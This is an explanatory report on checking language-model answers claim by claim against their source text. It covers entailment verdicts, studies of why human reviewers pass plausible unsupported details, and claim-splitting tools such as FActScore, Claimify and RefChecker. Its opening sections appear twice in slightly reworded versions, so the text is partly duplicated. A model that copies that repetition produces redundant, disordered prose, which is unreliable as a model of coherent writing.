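# Checking generated answers claim by claim against their source

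## What it means for a source to support a statement

Groundedness checking compares a language model's answer with the text it was meant to answer from, to find anything the model added. Developers use it on systems that answer questions from company documents, web pages or other reference material. The method involves splitting the answer into single statements and checking whether the text supports each one. This differs from checking whether a statement is true, and differs even more from judging whether it sounds true, though people and automated judges both tend to drift towards the latter.

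Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model has two sentences to work from: "Paris is the capital of France. It lies on the Seine." The model answers: "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine and has a population of 10 million people." The population figure is not in the source. This example adapts one in *Groundedness judge & scorer*, a manual page from the data-software company Databricks. The page describes a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to check answers. In the Databricks version, the source is only the first sentence, and the judge returns "no" for an answer that includes the population figure.

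Whether 10 million is the right population for Paris depends on which boundary is used, and Insee, France's statistics office, uses several. The city proper had 2,103,778 inhabitants on 1 January 2023, according to Insee's *Populations de référence 2023* (2026). The urban unit, which joins neighbouring municipalities when no gap of more than 200 metres separates their buildings, had 10,785,092 people in 411 municipalities in the 2017 census (Insee, 2021). With the commuter belt included, the total was 13,320,752 in 2023, according to Insee's *Population by size of functional areas Annual data 2023*. So 10 million is about 7% below the urban unit's population and nearly five times the city's.

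A population of 10 million will seem about right to a reader who half remembers the figure for the urban area, and absurd to one who knows the figure for the city itself. Neither reaction matters to the check, because the two source sentences contain no population figure.

### Where the source comes from

The *source* is the text that the model has to answer from. Many papers call it the context. Sometimes the user supplies it, for example by pasting in an article and asking for a summary. In other systems a program looks it up first, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

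The sample application in Databricks' manual is about as small as a RAG system can be. Its retriever, a function that returns documents, checks whether the user's question contains the word "mlflow". If so, it returns two sentences about MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects; if not, it returns one general sentence about machine learning. The program joins the returned sentences into a single string and puts it in the model's instructions, after the words "Answer based on this context". It then adds the user's question, and the model writes an answer.

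These steps don't prevent the model from using what it learned in training. Instructing it to answer from the context doesn't guarantee that it will, and if it was trained on much of the web, its training data included population figures for Paris many times. *Hallucination* is the usual term for generated content that the source does not support, and *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) attributes most of it to the model using facts from training that are unrelated to the source document.

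### Claims, entailment and the three verdicts

A *claim* is a statement in an answer that can be checked on its own. The Paris answer makes three claims: Paris is the capital of France, it lies on the Seine, and it has a population of 10 million. A checker has to judge them separately because their correct verdicts differ.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time of speaking. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because Harrison was 25 for only one year and the sentence doesn't specify which moment it refers to. Adding "when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" makes it pass. When a system produces the short version in a conversation, Rashkin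 and colleagues test the full version instead, which they call the explicature. Population claims also need a date and, as with Paris, a boundary.

A source *entails* a claim if a reader of the source would conclude that the claim is true. This is looser than logical proof. Anyone who reads "It lies on the Seine" in a passage about Paris will conclude that Paris lies on the Seine, although no rule of logic determines what "it" refers to. A later section covers how a program decides whether a source entails a claim.

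Each claim then gets one of three verdicts. It is *supported* if the source states or directly implies it. It is *contradicted* if it is incompatible with something in the source. Otherwise it is *not mentioned*. The word *unsupported* covers both contradicted and not mentioned. In the Paris answer, the capital and the river are supported, and the 10 million is not mentioned.

A checker would label an answer that named Lyon as the capital "contradicted", on the everyday assumption that a country has one capital. An answer that put Paris on the Loire is harder to label. Some cities lie on two rivers, so "It lies on the Seine" does not strictly rule out the Loire, though most readers would assume it does. Choosing between "contradicted" and "not mentioned" depends on background knowledge, and two careful people can choose differently, though they would still agree that the source does not support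 the claim about the Loire.

Rashkin and colleagues test for support by putting "According to the source" in front of a claim and asking whether an ordinary hearer would accept the result. The test needs no technical vocabulary. I think it works because the added phrase changes the question from whether the claim is true to whether the source says it.

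## What it means for a source to support a statement

Groundedness checking looks for anything in a language model's answer that the model added to the text it had to answer from. Developers use it on systems that answer questions from company documents, web pages or other reference material. The method splits the answer into single statements and checks whether the text supports each one. This differs from checking whether a statement is true, and differs even more from checking whether it sounds true, which people and automated judges both tend to drift towards.

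Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model's source reads, "Paris is the capital of France. It lies on the Seine." The model answers, "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine and has a population of 10 million people." The source doesn't give the population, so it doesn't support that part of the answer. This example adapts one in *Groundedness judge & scorer*, a manual page from the data-software company Databricks. The page describes a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to check answers. Databricks' version uses only the first sentence as the source, and the judge returns "no" for an answer that includes the population of 10 million.

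Whether 10 million is the right population for Paris depends on the boundary used, and France's statistics office, Insee, uses several. The city proper had 2,103,778 inhabitants on 1 January 2023, according to Insee's *Populations de référence 2023* (2026). Insee also groups neighbouring municipalities into one urban unit when no gap of more than 200 metres separates their buildings. On that definition, Paris had 10,785,092 inhabitants across 411 municipalities in the 2017 census (Insee, 2021). With the commuter belt included, the total was 13,320,752 in 2023, according to Insee's *Population by size of functional areas Annual data 2023*. The figure of 10 million is therefore about 7% too low for the urban area and nearly five times the population of the city proper.

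The two sentences contain no population figure, so the check does not depend on whether 10 million seems about right to a reader who half remembers the urban figure or absurd to one who knows the city's own figure.

### Where the source comes from

The *source*, which many papers call the context, is the text that the model has to answer from. Sometimes the user supplies it, for example by pasting in an article and asking for a summary. In other systems, a program looks it up first, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

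The sample application in Databricks' manual is a minimal RAG system. It sends the user's question to a retriever, a function that returns documents. If the question contains the word "mlflow", the retriever returns two sentences about MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects. Otherwise, it returns one general sentence about machine learning. The program joins the returned text into a single string and puts it in the model's instructions, after the words "Answer based on this context". It then adds the user's question, and the model writes an answer.

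These steps, including the instruction to answer from the context, don't stop the model from using what it learned in training. The training data of any large model will include population figures for Paris many times. *Hallucination* is the field's usual word for generated content that the source does not support, and *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives as its usual explanation that the model includes facts from training that are unrelated to the document.

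### Claims, entailment and the three verdicts

A *claim* is one statement from an answer that somebody can check on its own. The Paris answer contains three: that Paris is the capital of France, that it lies on the Seine, and that it has a population of 10 million people. A checker has to separate them because they deserve different verdicts.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was spoken. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, though less obviously, because Harrison was 25 for only one year and the sentence doesn't specify when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes. When a system produces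 the short version in the middle of a conversation, Rashkin and colleagues test the full version instead, which they call the explicature. Population claims also mean little without a date and, as Paris shows, a boundary.

*Entailment* is the relation between a text and a claim when a reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true. This is looser than logical proof. From "It lies on the Seine" any reader concludes that Paris lies on the Seine, although no rule of logic fixes what "it" refers to. (How a program computes entailment is a matter for a later section.)

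Each claim then gets one of three verdicts. It is *supported* if the source states it or it follows directly from the source. It is *contradicted* if it is incompatible with something in the source. Otherwise it is *not mentioned*. The word *unsupported* covers both contradicted and not mentioned. In the Paris answer, the capital and the river are supported, and the figure of 10 million is not mentioned.

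An answer that named Lyon as the capital would be labeled "contradicted", given the everyday assumption that a country has one capital. An answer that put Paris on the Loire is harder to label. Most readers would take "It lies on the Seine" to rule out the Loire, but it does not strictly do so, because some cities lie on two rivers. The choice between "contradicted" and "not mentioned" depends on background knowledge, so two careful people can label the same claim differently, though they would still agree that the source does not support it.

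Rashkin and colleagues offer a nontechnical test for support, which is to put "According to the source" in front of a claim and ask whether an ordinary hearer would accept the result. "Paris has a population of 10 million people" is a claim about a city. Adding "According to the source" makes it a claim about the source, which here is two short sentences of text, and that claim is plainly wrong however many people live in Paris.

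A source can clearly support a claim that takes some reasoning to reach, but it can be hard to decide how much reasoning to allow. If a source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim that he was 25 at the time, which takes a subtraction. They give a second example that is harder to judge. A source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical edition, which the source specifies only for the first.

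Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition does not settle such cases. It requires that a "generic hearer" would agree "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the check also chooses how strict to be. They chose a strict standard, telling their annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys and to fail an output that changed even slight details or left out important context. They also had five people judge each item, since real hearers differ in what they know.

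Strictness matters most where a claim reuses the source's own words. In an example from Databricks' manual, the source states only that Databricks created MLflow and that MLflow became open source in 2018. The generated answer is that Databricks created MLflow in 2018 and that it has over 10,000 contributors. The unsupported contributor count is easy to catch, but the date is harder because "2018" appears in both texts. In the source, 2018 is the year of the open-source release, and a company can build software well before releasing it, so on a strict reading the source does not give the year of creation.

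### Supported and true

*Groundedness*, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which the source supports an answer's claims. *Factual accuracy* is whether a claim is true, whatever the source contains. A claim can be supported and true, supported but false, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Paris lies on the Seine." | "Paris lies on the Loire", checked against a source that names the wrong river. |
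| **Unsupported** | "The Paris urban area has more than 10 million inhabitants." | "The city proper of Paris has 10 million inhabitants." |

The claim in the running example belongs on the left of the bottom row if "Paris" means the urban area and on the right if it means the city. Either way, the verdict is "not mentioned", and a checker (any program or model that decides whether a source supports a claim) can reach it without any information about French municipal boundaries.

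A claim can be supported by its source and still be false, because the source is wrong or out of date. Insee's count for the city of Paris was 2,187,526 in 2017 and about 84,000 lower in 2023. If a system retrieves a page from 2017 and repeats its figure as the current one, the answer will probably pass a groundedness check even though it is out of date. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge and accept this limit. They avoid judging whether statements are factual, treat the source as the reference, and leave its trustworthiness to a separate measure of source quality.

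The opposite case is a statement that is true but unsupported. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, uses the term "factual hallucination" for correct information that the document does not contain. One article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it does not give the year of the election. A summary from a fine-tuned GPT model correctly added the year, 2016. The same summary called the politician "Zac Goldwin", and there was no Conservative MP of that name. A single sentence can therefore contain one unsupported detail that is true and another that is false, and readers cannot tell from its style which is which.

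Maynez and colleagues assessed support and truth separately. To judge support, annotators compared each summary with its article and marked the words that the article did not back. To judge truth, annotators could also search Wikipedia and Google. Checking factual accuracy may require evidence beyond the source, which is all that a groundedness check needs. Whether a true but unsupported detail counts as an error depends on what the answer is for.

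Support also depends on what the retriever finds. If a user asks the toy MLflow application for the capital of France, the retriever returns only one sentence, about training models on data. The answer "Paris" would be correct, but the source would not support it.

### Why "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are unsafe words

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, and usually credit Maynez and colleagues with the distinction. Their version separates the two by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or ideas from the document, while an extrinsic one adds something the document doesn't mention, such as the year 2016.

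Later papers often define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. In *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them*, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the document, and an extrinsic one is a fact that cannot be verified from it. If the document reports an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a sentence about a flood that the document never mentions is extrinsic. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) uses the same definitions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) combines the later definition of intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, with the original definition of extrinsic ones, which arise from ignoring it.

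The definitions classify some errors differently. One system's summary of the Goldsmith article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues label this intrinsic because both Khan and the office of mayor appear in the article. But their stated objection is only that the article does not confirm it, which makes it extrinsic under the later definition. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel". Maynez and colleagues label that extrinsic because the name does not appear in the article. Under the later definition it is intrinsic, because it contradicts the article, which gives his first name as Zac.

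Their most awkward case involves a human writer. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without establishing that he held it. A journalist who then writes "President Obama" has, by their definition, produced an intrinsic hallucination, even though the phrase is true and the article does not contradict it. A reader who took "intrinsic" to mean "contradicts the source" would misunderstand what the journalist did and misread any count of intrinsic hallucinations that included it.

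This report therefore uses the labels supported, contradicted and not mentioned. They correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral, the three outputs of a standard entailment classifier, which Maynez and colleagues also ran on their summaries. The source has to entail the claim, and it will usually contain much that the claim leaves out. Maynez and colleagues mistakenly reverse this relation when they discuss the classifier, writing that a summary should ideally entail its document, but they describe it correctly elsewhere in the paper.

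## Why human reviewers pass plausible details

A person can check the Paris answer against its two-sentence source in a few seconds. Most reviewers have more to read, perhaps several pages of source and a summary of ten or fifteen sentences. With that much to read, people do pass statements that the source doesn't support, and two studies of summaries document this case by case. The reasons are less certain. One likely reason comes from psychology experiments on memory for stories, decades older than language models. Another is based on reasoning, not measurement, about how long it takes to search a text.

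### Remembering what the text left out

A reviewer who reads the source once and then turns to the answer compares the answer with a memory of the source. Bower, Black and Turner studied one way such memories go wrong (*Scripts in Memory for Text*, 1979). They use *script* to mean a person's general knowledge of a routine. The script for a visit to the doctor includes checking in with the receptionist, waiting, and having a nurse take your blood pressure. No story about such a visit mentions every step, and readers fill in the rest.

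In one experiment, 18 students had ten minutes to read 18 stories of about eight lines each. After 20 minutes on another task, they wrote down each story from its title. They were told to be accurate and to keep the original wording where they could. When students had read only one story about a routine, 19% of the actions they wrote down were steps of the routine that the story had never mentioned. The share was 31% when they had read two stories of the same kind, such as visits to a doctor and a dentist, and 28% when they had read three.

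A second experiment comes closer to reviewing, because it gave people a statement and asked whether they had read it. This time 45 students read the stories, worked on something else for half an hour, and then rated 144 statements from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). The average ratings were:

| Stories read about the same routine | Actions the story mentioned | Steps of the routine it left out | Other false statements |
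|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The false statements in the last column typically took an action from the stories and gave it to the wrong person or put it in the wrong place. The students rejected these firmly, even though they weren't absurd. They were much less sure about the missing steps, and after two stories of the same kind they leaned towards thinking they had read them. Their errors were concentrated on details that fitted the stories, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them.

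If this carries over to reviewing, the people most at risk are those who read many similar documents, such as insurance claims or discharge letters, because they have the strongest expectations about what the next one will contain. This is an inference from experiments in which students could not look back at the stories, as reviewers usually can with a source. The experiments also tested typical actions in a routine, and a population of 10 million is not one, so Bower and colleagues give no reason to think that a reader would remember seeing that figure in a text that lacked it.

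### Searching for something that isn't there

Reviewers can go back to the source for every claim, but unsupported claims take more work to check than supported ones. A reviewer checking "Paris lies on the Seine" can stop at the sentence that names the river. If the source doesn't give the city's population, a reviewer checking that figure has to search to the end. If the supporting sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-page source, the reviewer reads ten pages on average to confirm a claim and all 20 to establish that the source doesn't mention it. Someone who has already read the source can often go straight to the right page for a supported claim, but has no such page to turn to for an unsupported one.

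Text search is of limited help to reviewers because it can miss passages that support a claim and find matches that mean something else. A search for "10 million" will not find "10,785,092 inhabitants", and a source can support a claim while sharing hardly any words with it, as with George Harrison's age. In the MLflow example from Databricks' manual, a reviewer who searches for "2018" and stops at the match will pass a wrong reading of the date.

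A reviewer who gives up a search halfway has to decide on some other ground, and the easiest is whether the claim sounds right. Bower and colleagues proposed a similar model of recognition. In their model, a person first looks for the statement among specific memories of the text, and a match produces a quick, confident "yes". Without a match, the person compares the statement with the script, their general knowledge of the routine. If the statement fits no step of the routine, the person confidently answers "no". If it does fit, the answer depends on how active that step is in memory, and the person gives it with less confidence. People therefore use general knowledge only after failing to find the actual sentence, which is the situation of a reviewer who can't find a plausible claim in the source.

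Their model describes a search through memory, though, and applying it to a search through pages is a guess. *For the record*, a review of note-taking software in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes a related point about omissions, which clinicians may find especially hard to identify because they have to notice what is missing from the draft. An invented detail is missing from the source instead, and the draft looks complete.

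### One verdict for a whole answer

Reviewers often give a single verdict on a whole answer. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence is enough to fail the answer. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether people follow that rule or pass a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks, which are collections of summaries, each with a single pass-or-fail verdict. AggreFact-CNN contains news summaries. AggreFact-Other is mostly answers to questions, so it is the closest to the Paris example. DiverSumm covers longer material such as government reports and scientific papers, and HaluEval is a large set built from news articles. None of them had verdicts on single sentences in the form the study needed, so they got those from five judge models (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B). Each judge received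 the source and one sentence at a time, with instructions to reject the sentence when in doubt.

They then combined the sentence verdicts in two ways. The *minimum*, the strict rule, is 0 if any sentence fails. The *mean* is the share of sentences that pass. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If the benchmark's verdicts correlate better with the mean than with the minimum, that suggests the reviewers were giving partial credit.

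The minimum and the mean are hard to tell apart, because their correlations with a reviewer's verdicts can be close even when the reviewer is perfectly strict. Suppose every summary has three sentences, each supported with probability *p* independently of the others. If the judges are perfect, the minimum matches a strict reviewer exactly, so its correlation is 1. The mean's squared correlation with the same reviewer is 3*p*² / (1 + *p* + *p*²), so at *p* = 0.9 its correlation is about 0.95.

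Real judges also make mistakes, which affect the minimum more than the mean. Under the minimum, a judge that is wrong about one sentence in ten will fail 27% of fully supported three-sentence summaries, while their mean score drops only to 0.9. The mean may therefore fit better because reviewers are lenient or because judges are unreliable. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand, estimated each judge's error rate, and calculated how high that rate would have to be to produce the result without any leniency.

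| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean fits better | Correlation for the largest judge (minimum, mean) | Passed summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
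| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. HaluEval has the clearest gap, but lenient reviewing can't be the cause, because no reviewer gave its verdicts. Its builders counted each article's original summary as correct and had ChatGPT write a second version with errors. In AggreFact-Other, the sentence-splitting program produced so many fragments that 54% of them were discarded during hand-labelling. Only about 4% of the remaining summaries contained both supported and unsupported sentences, and the minimum and the mean can differ only in those. The judges found such a mixture in 47% of the benchmark, so at least part of that gap probably comes from the judges.

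On AggreFact-CNN, the judges' error rates had to stay below 17.5%. The estimates were between 12% and 16%, but they were based on only 25 summaries, and the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals ranged from 22% to 26%. The paper's text describes these intervals as below the limit, which contradicts its own figures.

Zhang and colleagues explain the small gaps with a simulation. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if averaging produced 60% of the verdicts. That is a fair point, but it also means the correlations can't show that the reviewers weren't averaging.

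Their audit is better evidence. For each benchmark, they read up to 25 summaries against the source, choosing from those that the benchmark had passed but in which all five judges objected to at least one sentence. They confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported, or 37 of 51 excluding HaluEval. One news summary said Barcelona was six points clear, but in the article the team was six games away from the title. A summary of a meeting about remote control design included screen size and speech recognition as important features, though nobody at the meeting had mentioned them.

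Some of the confirmed errors, such as a leftover link to a newspaper's Manchester United coverage, are not plausible details. The auditors also wrote the paper, and they had to label only the sentences that the judge models had flagged, so they knew where the models had found problems.

The audit doesn't show why errors pass either, because a reviewer who notices an error and forgives it gives the same verdict as one who never notices it. In some of the older datasets in these benchmarks, nobody formed an overall impression of the summary. In CLIFF, for example, annotators marked individual words, and the benchmark's builders failed every summary that had a mark, so any error that passed was one the annotators had missed or hadn't counted as an error. It is well established that people pass summaries with unsupported sentences, and averaging is a reasonable hypothesis for how they do it,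 but the support for that hypothesis is mixed.

The same thing happens inside single sentences. Zhang and colleagues took 10,270 summary sentences that people had judged individually, had a model split each into about five smaller statements, and gave those to the same five model judges. All five judges rejected at least one statement in 13.9% of the sentences that people had passed in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The researchers checked 20 of these sentences by hand and confirmed errors in nine. The other eleven were false alarms, so agreement among all five models doesn't prove that a statement is wrong.

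One of the nine real errors was in a sentence that called a disease a "rare autosomal recessive disorder", when the source gave the pattern of inheritance but never described the disease as rare. Another sentence reported that a resolution had passed unanimously, when the source recorded only that the ayes had it. Each addition is a word or two in an otherwise correct sentence, like the population in the Paris answer.

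### Reviewers who agree and are still wrong

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tried hiring better reviewers, having them check summaries of fiction sentence by sentence, and trusting the result when they agreed. The researchers collected 32 short stories from Reddit, averaging under 800 words, and had GPT and Claude models write three summaries of each. The stories were obscure enough that the models and reviewers had probably never seen summaries of them.

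The pass rate depended heavily on who reviewed the summaries. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the 96 summaries. Freelancers from Upwork, asked the same question, passed 64%. Subbiah and colleagues then had three Upwork annotators judge every sentence separately and explain each objection in writing. A summary failed if at least two of the three objected to the same sentence. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Many projects would have accepted their labels as the truth without further checking.

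Instead, three of the paper's authors reviewed the summaries without seeing those labels. Before discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. They discussed the rest until they agreed, and the whole job took about ten hours, or about six minutes per summary. These experts failed 19 summaries that the annotators had passed, and passed 11 that the annotators had failed. The annotators' objections to those 11 held up on rereading.

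A third group of reviewers had help. GPT-4 proposed several possible errors in each summary, and three new Upwork workers read the proposals, answered each one in writing, and then gave a verdict on the summary. Subbiah and colleagues call this the hybrid method. After checking its objections by hand, they merged the results of all three methods and counted 60 summaries with at least one error:

| Method | Flawed summaries failed (of 60) | Flawed summaries that only this method failed |
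|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 |
| Experts, whole summaries | 43 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 6 |

So the annotators agreed well with each other and still missed errors in 25 summaries. In some of these, one annotator may have spotted the error but been outvoted. One error that only the hybrid method caught was in the summary of a story about a rescue team. The summary says the team was about to leave when the radio came back to life. In the story, the rescuers look at each other and the radio flares up, with no sign that anyone is leaving. Rescuers about to give up are so common in this kind of story that a reader can easily supply the detail, which looks very like the effect Bower and colleagues measured. But Subbiah and colleagues didn't test for that effect, and the annotators may have missed the error for more ordinary reasons.

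The hybrid method found additional errors, but its reviewers also failed 15 of the 36 summaries in which nobody found a genuine error. A plausible objection can mislead people as easily as a plausible detail can. For example, GPT-4 objected that a character called Hope was not a victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The reviewers accepted this, although Hope says in the story that the curse has shaped her own life.

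When Upwork reviewers judged each sentence instead of the whole summary, the share of summaries they passed hardly changed, from 64% to 63.5%. It should have fallen more if, as in the averaging hypothesis, reviewers went wrong mainly by forming one impression of the whole. The comparison is rough because the two procedures counted votes differently, but it suggests that reviewers miss many of these errors even when looking directly at the sentence.

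These findings come from only 96 summaries and a handful of reviewers. Fiction is also hard to check because so much of a story's meaning is implied. Recognizing some of the errors requires reading a double meaning correctly, which is seldom necessary when checking claims against a document like a company's refund policy.

### Doctors checking drafts at work

Doctors who check software-drafted notes between patients have less time than paid annotators, who can take as long as they like over a single task. For two months in 2024, 31 physicians used a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. They produced 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%, for invented content and other errors, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

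The study covered ordinary practice with real patients, but it can't measure how much the doctors missed, because their evaluations include only the errors they noticed. The source is also awkward to check against because it is a conversation. Doctors first check the draft against their memory of it, and checking the actual words requires a recording or a transcript. A routine consultation is close to the kind of event for which Bower and colleagues found memory least reliable, though their students had read about the visits rather than taken part in them.

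Doctors' accounts of their own checking vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using ambient AI software. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in between 10% and 30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Those 16% may have better software, or they may notice fewer errors. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it only covers errors that doctors noticed.

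*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured what professionals miss in a related task, with the evidence in full view. The researchers had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

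The sham system produced only a category on a standard scale, with no drafted text, so these percentages are not direct evidence about invented details in notes. Still, they make it hard to believe that showing an expert the source is enough protection. According to the same review, it is plausible but untested that fluent writing adds to the effect.

### What people catch with the source open

People who compare a draft with its source line by line do find invented details, including very plausible ones. The annotators in Subbiah and colleagues' study missed a lot, but they rejected 35 of the 60 flawed summaries, and their objections were sound. The researchers therefore recommend checking by sentence or by claim when false alarms are a serious problem, and adding a second method when misses are.

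Studies of clinical document review suggest the same. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word, unlike an invented follow-up appointment, often makes its sentence nonsensical. In another study, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors that researchers planted in 200 reports, and less senior colleagues found 80.0%. These errors included spelling mistakes, which a reader can spot without checking a source.

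*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* offers a closer parallel to the Paris answer. Reviewers compared GPT's summaries with the original notes and found 11 cases of invented follow-up arrangements and seven of invented advice on when to come back. Both are standard in emergency department discharges, so a reader might expect to have seen them. In 15 more cases, the summary filled in a passage that was redacted in the original note, once with "headache".

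*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes one AI-written summary of a simulated patient record, which stated that a diabetes drug had been increased "due to worsening control". That is a common reason to increase a diabetes drug, and few doctors would question it. The clinician who rated the summary found the error by checking the full record, where the reason given was that the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The repeat blood test that would have shown whether control was getting worse had not yet taken place.

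## Splitting an answer into claims

The Paris answer is one sentence, and most of it is right, but its last clause contains both a river mentioned in the source and an invented population. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence can fail the whole sentence, including the capital and the river, or pass it because most of it is right and miss the invented population.

For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had freelancers check biographies written by three AI systems against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Some earlier projects labelled mixed sentences "partial support", but annotators can disagree about what counts as partial. Others failed any sentence with an unsupported part. Min and colleagues point out that under this rule, a biography with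 a third of its facts wrong can score zero, the same as one with nine-tenths wrong.

Splitting gives each statement its own verdict. The Paris answer becomes:

1. Paris is the capital of France.
2. Paris lies on the Seine.
3. Paris has a population of 10 million people.

Even this small job requires some rewriting. In the original sentence, the word "which" introduces both the river and the population, so a program that cut the sentence at its comma and its "and" would give the checker "has a population of 10 million people" without naming the city. The splitter (the program or model that separates the claims) has to put "Paris" back.

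### From answer to claims

Most current splitters are prompted language models. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe one, Claimify, in detail in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and processes each sentence in three stages, using neighbouring sentences as context.

The model first selects the parts of the answer that can be checked. It drops sentences with no factual content and removes uncheckable words from the rest. For example, it cuts "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes."

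Next, Claimify looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", the model must identify who "they" are, which policy, and which year. Grammar can be ambiguous too. If a sentence credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, each company may have seen both advances or only one. The model resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, for instance because the context mentions that one company builds solar panels and the other saves water on farms. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking claims the answer may not have made, but it also means an invented figure in a discarded sentence goes unchecked.

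In the last stage, the model splits the remaining text into claims that each stand alone. It puts anything it has inferred in square brackets so that people reading the verdict can see which words it added. For example, if a system is asked about celebrities' views on the Middle East and answers "John has called for peace", the claim becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

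A claim also needs its dates and conditions to stand alone, as with George Harrison's age and the release of his album. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs "In the US" in front of it.

Software then has to read the list of claims, and models sometimes return a list that it can't parse. When this happens, the system in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tries again, up to three times.

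### Sentences, atomic facts and triples

Systems differ in how small they make the pieces:

| Unit | What the checker receives from the Paris answer |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The whole sentence, once |
| Atomic fact, as in FActScore | "Paris is the capital of France." "Paris lies on the Seine." "Paris has a population of 10 million people." |
| Triple, as in RefChecker | (Paris, capital of, France) (Paris, lies on, Seine) (Paris, population, 10 million) |

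Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. For their dataset, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted lists of facts from biographies, and people corrected them. The biographies averaged between six and ten sentences and produced between 26 and 41 facts each. FActScore is the share of those facts that a chosen source supports.

Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) argue in *RefChecker* that short sentences are hard to define and often overlap. They instead use triples of a subject, a relation and an object. RAGChecker, a related tool for testing retrieval-augmented generation, extracts claims from both the model's answer and a reference answer, so it can also count what the model left out.

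Hu, Ru and colleagues ran seven checkers on 2,100 answers, comparing four units of checking: whole answers, sentences, atomic facts and triples. They counted an answer as contradicted if any piece of it was contradicted. Checking by sentence scored about 5 points higher, out of 100, than checking the whole answer at once. Atomic facts scored 3.5 points lower than sentences. Triples scored highest, about 10 points above whole answers, but the test probably favours them because its answer key consisted of human verdicts on triples.

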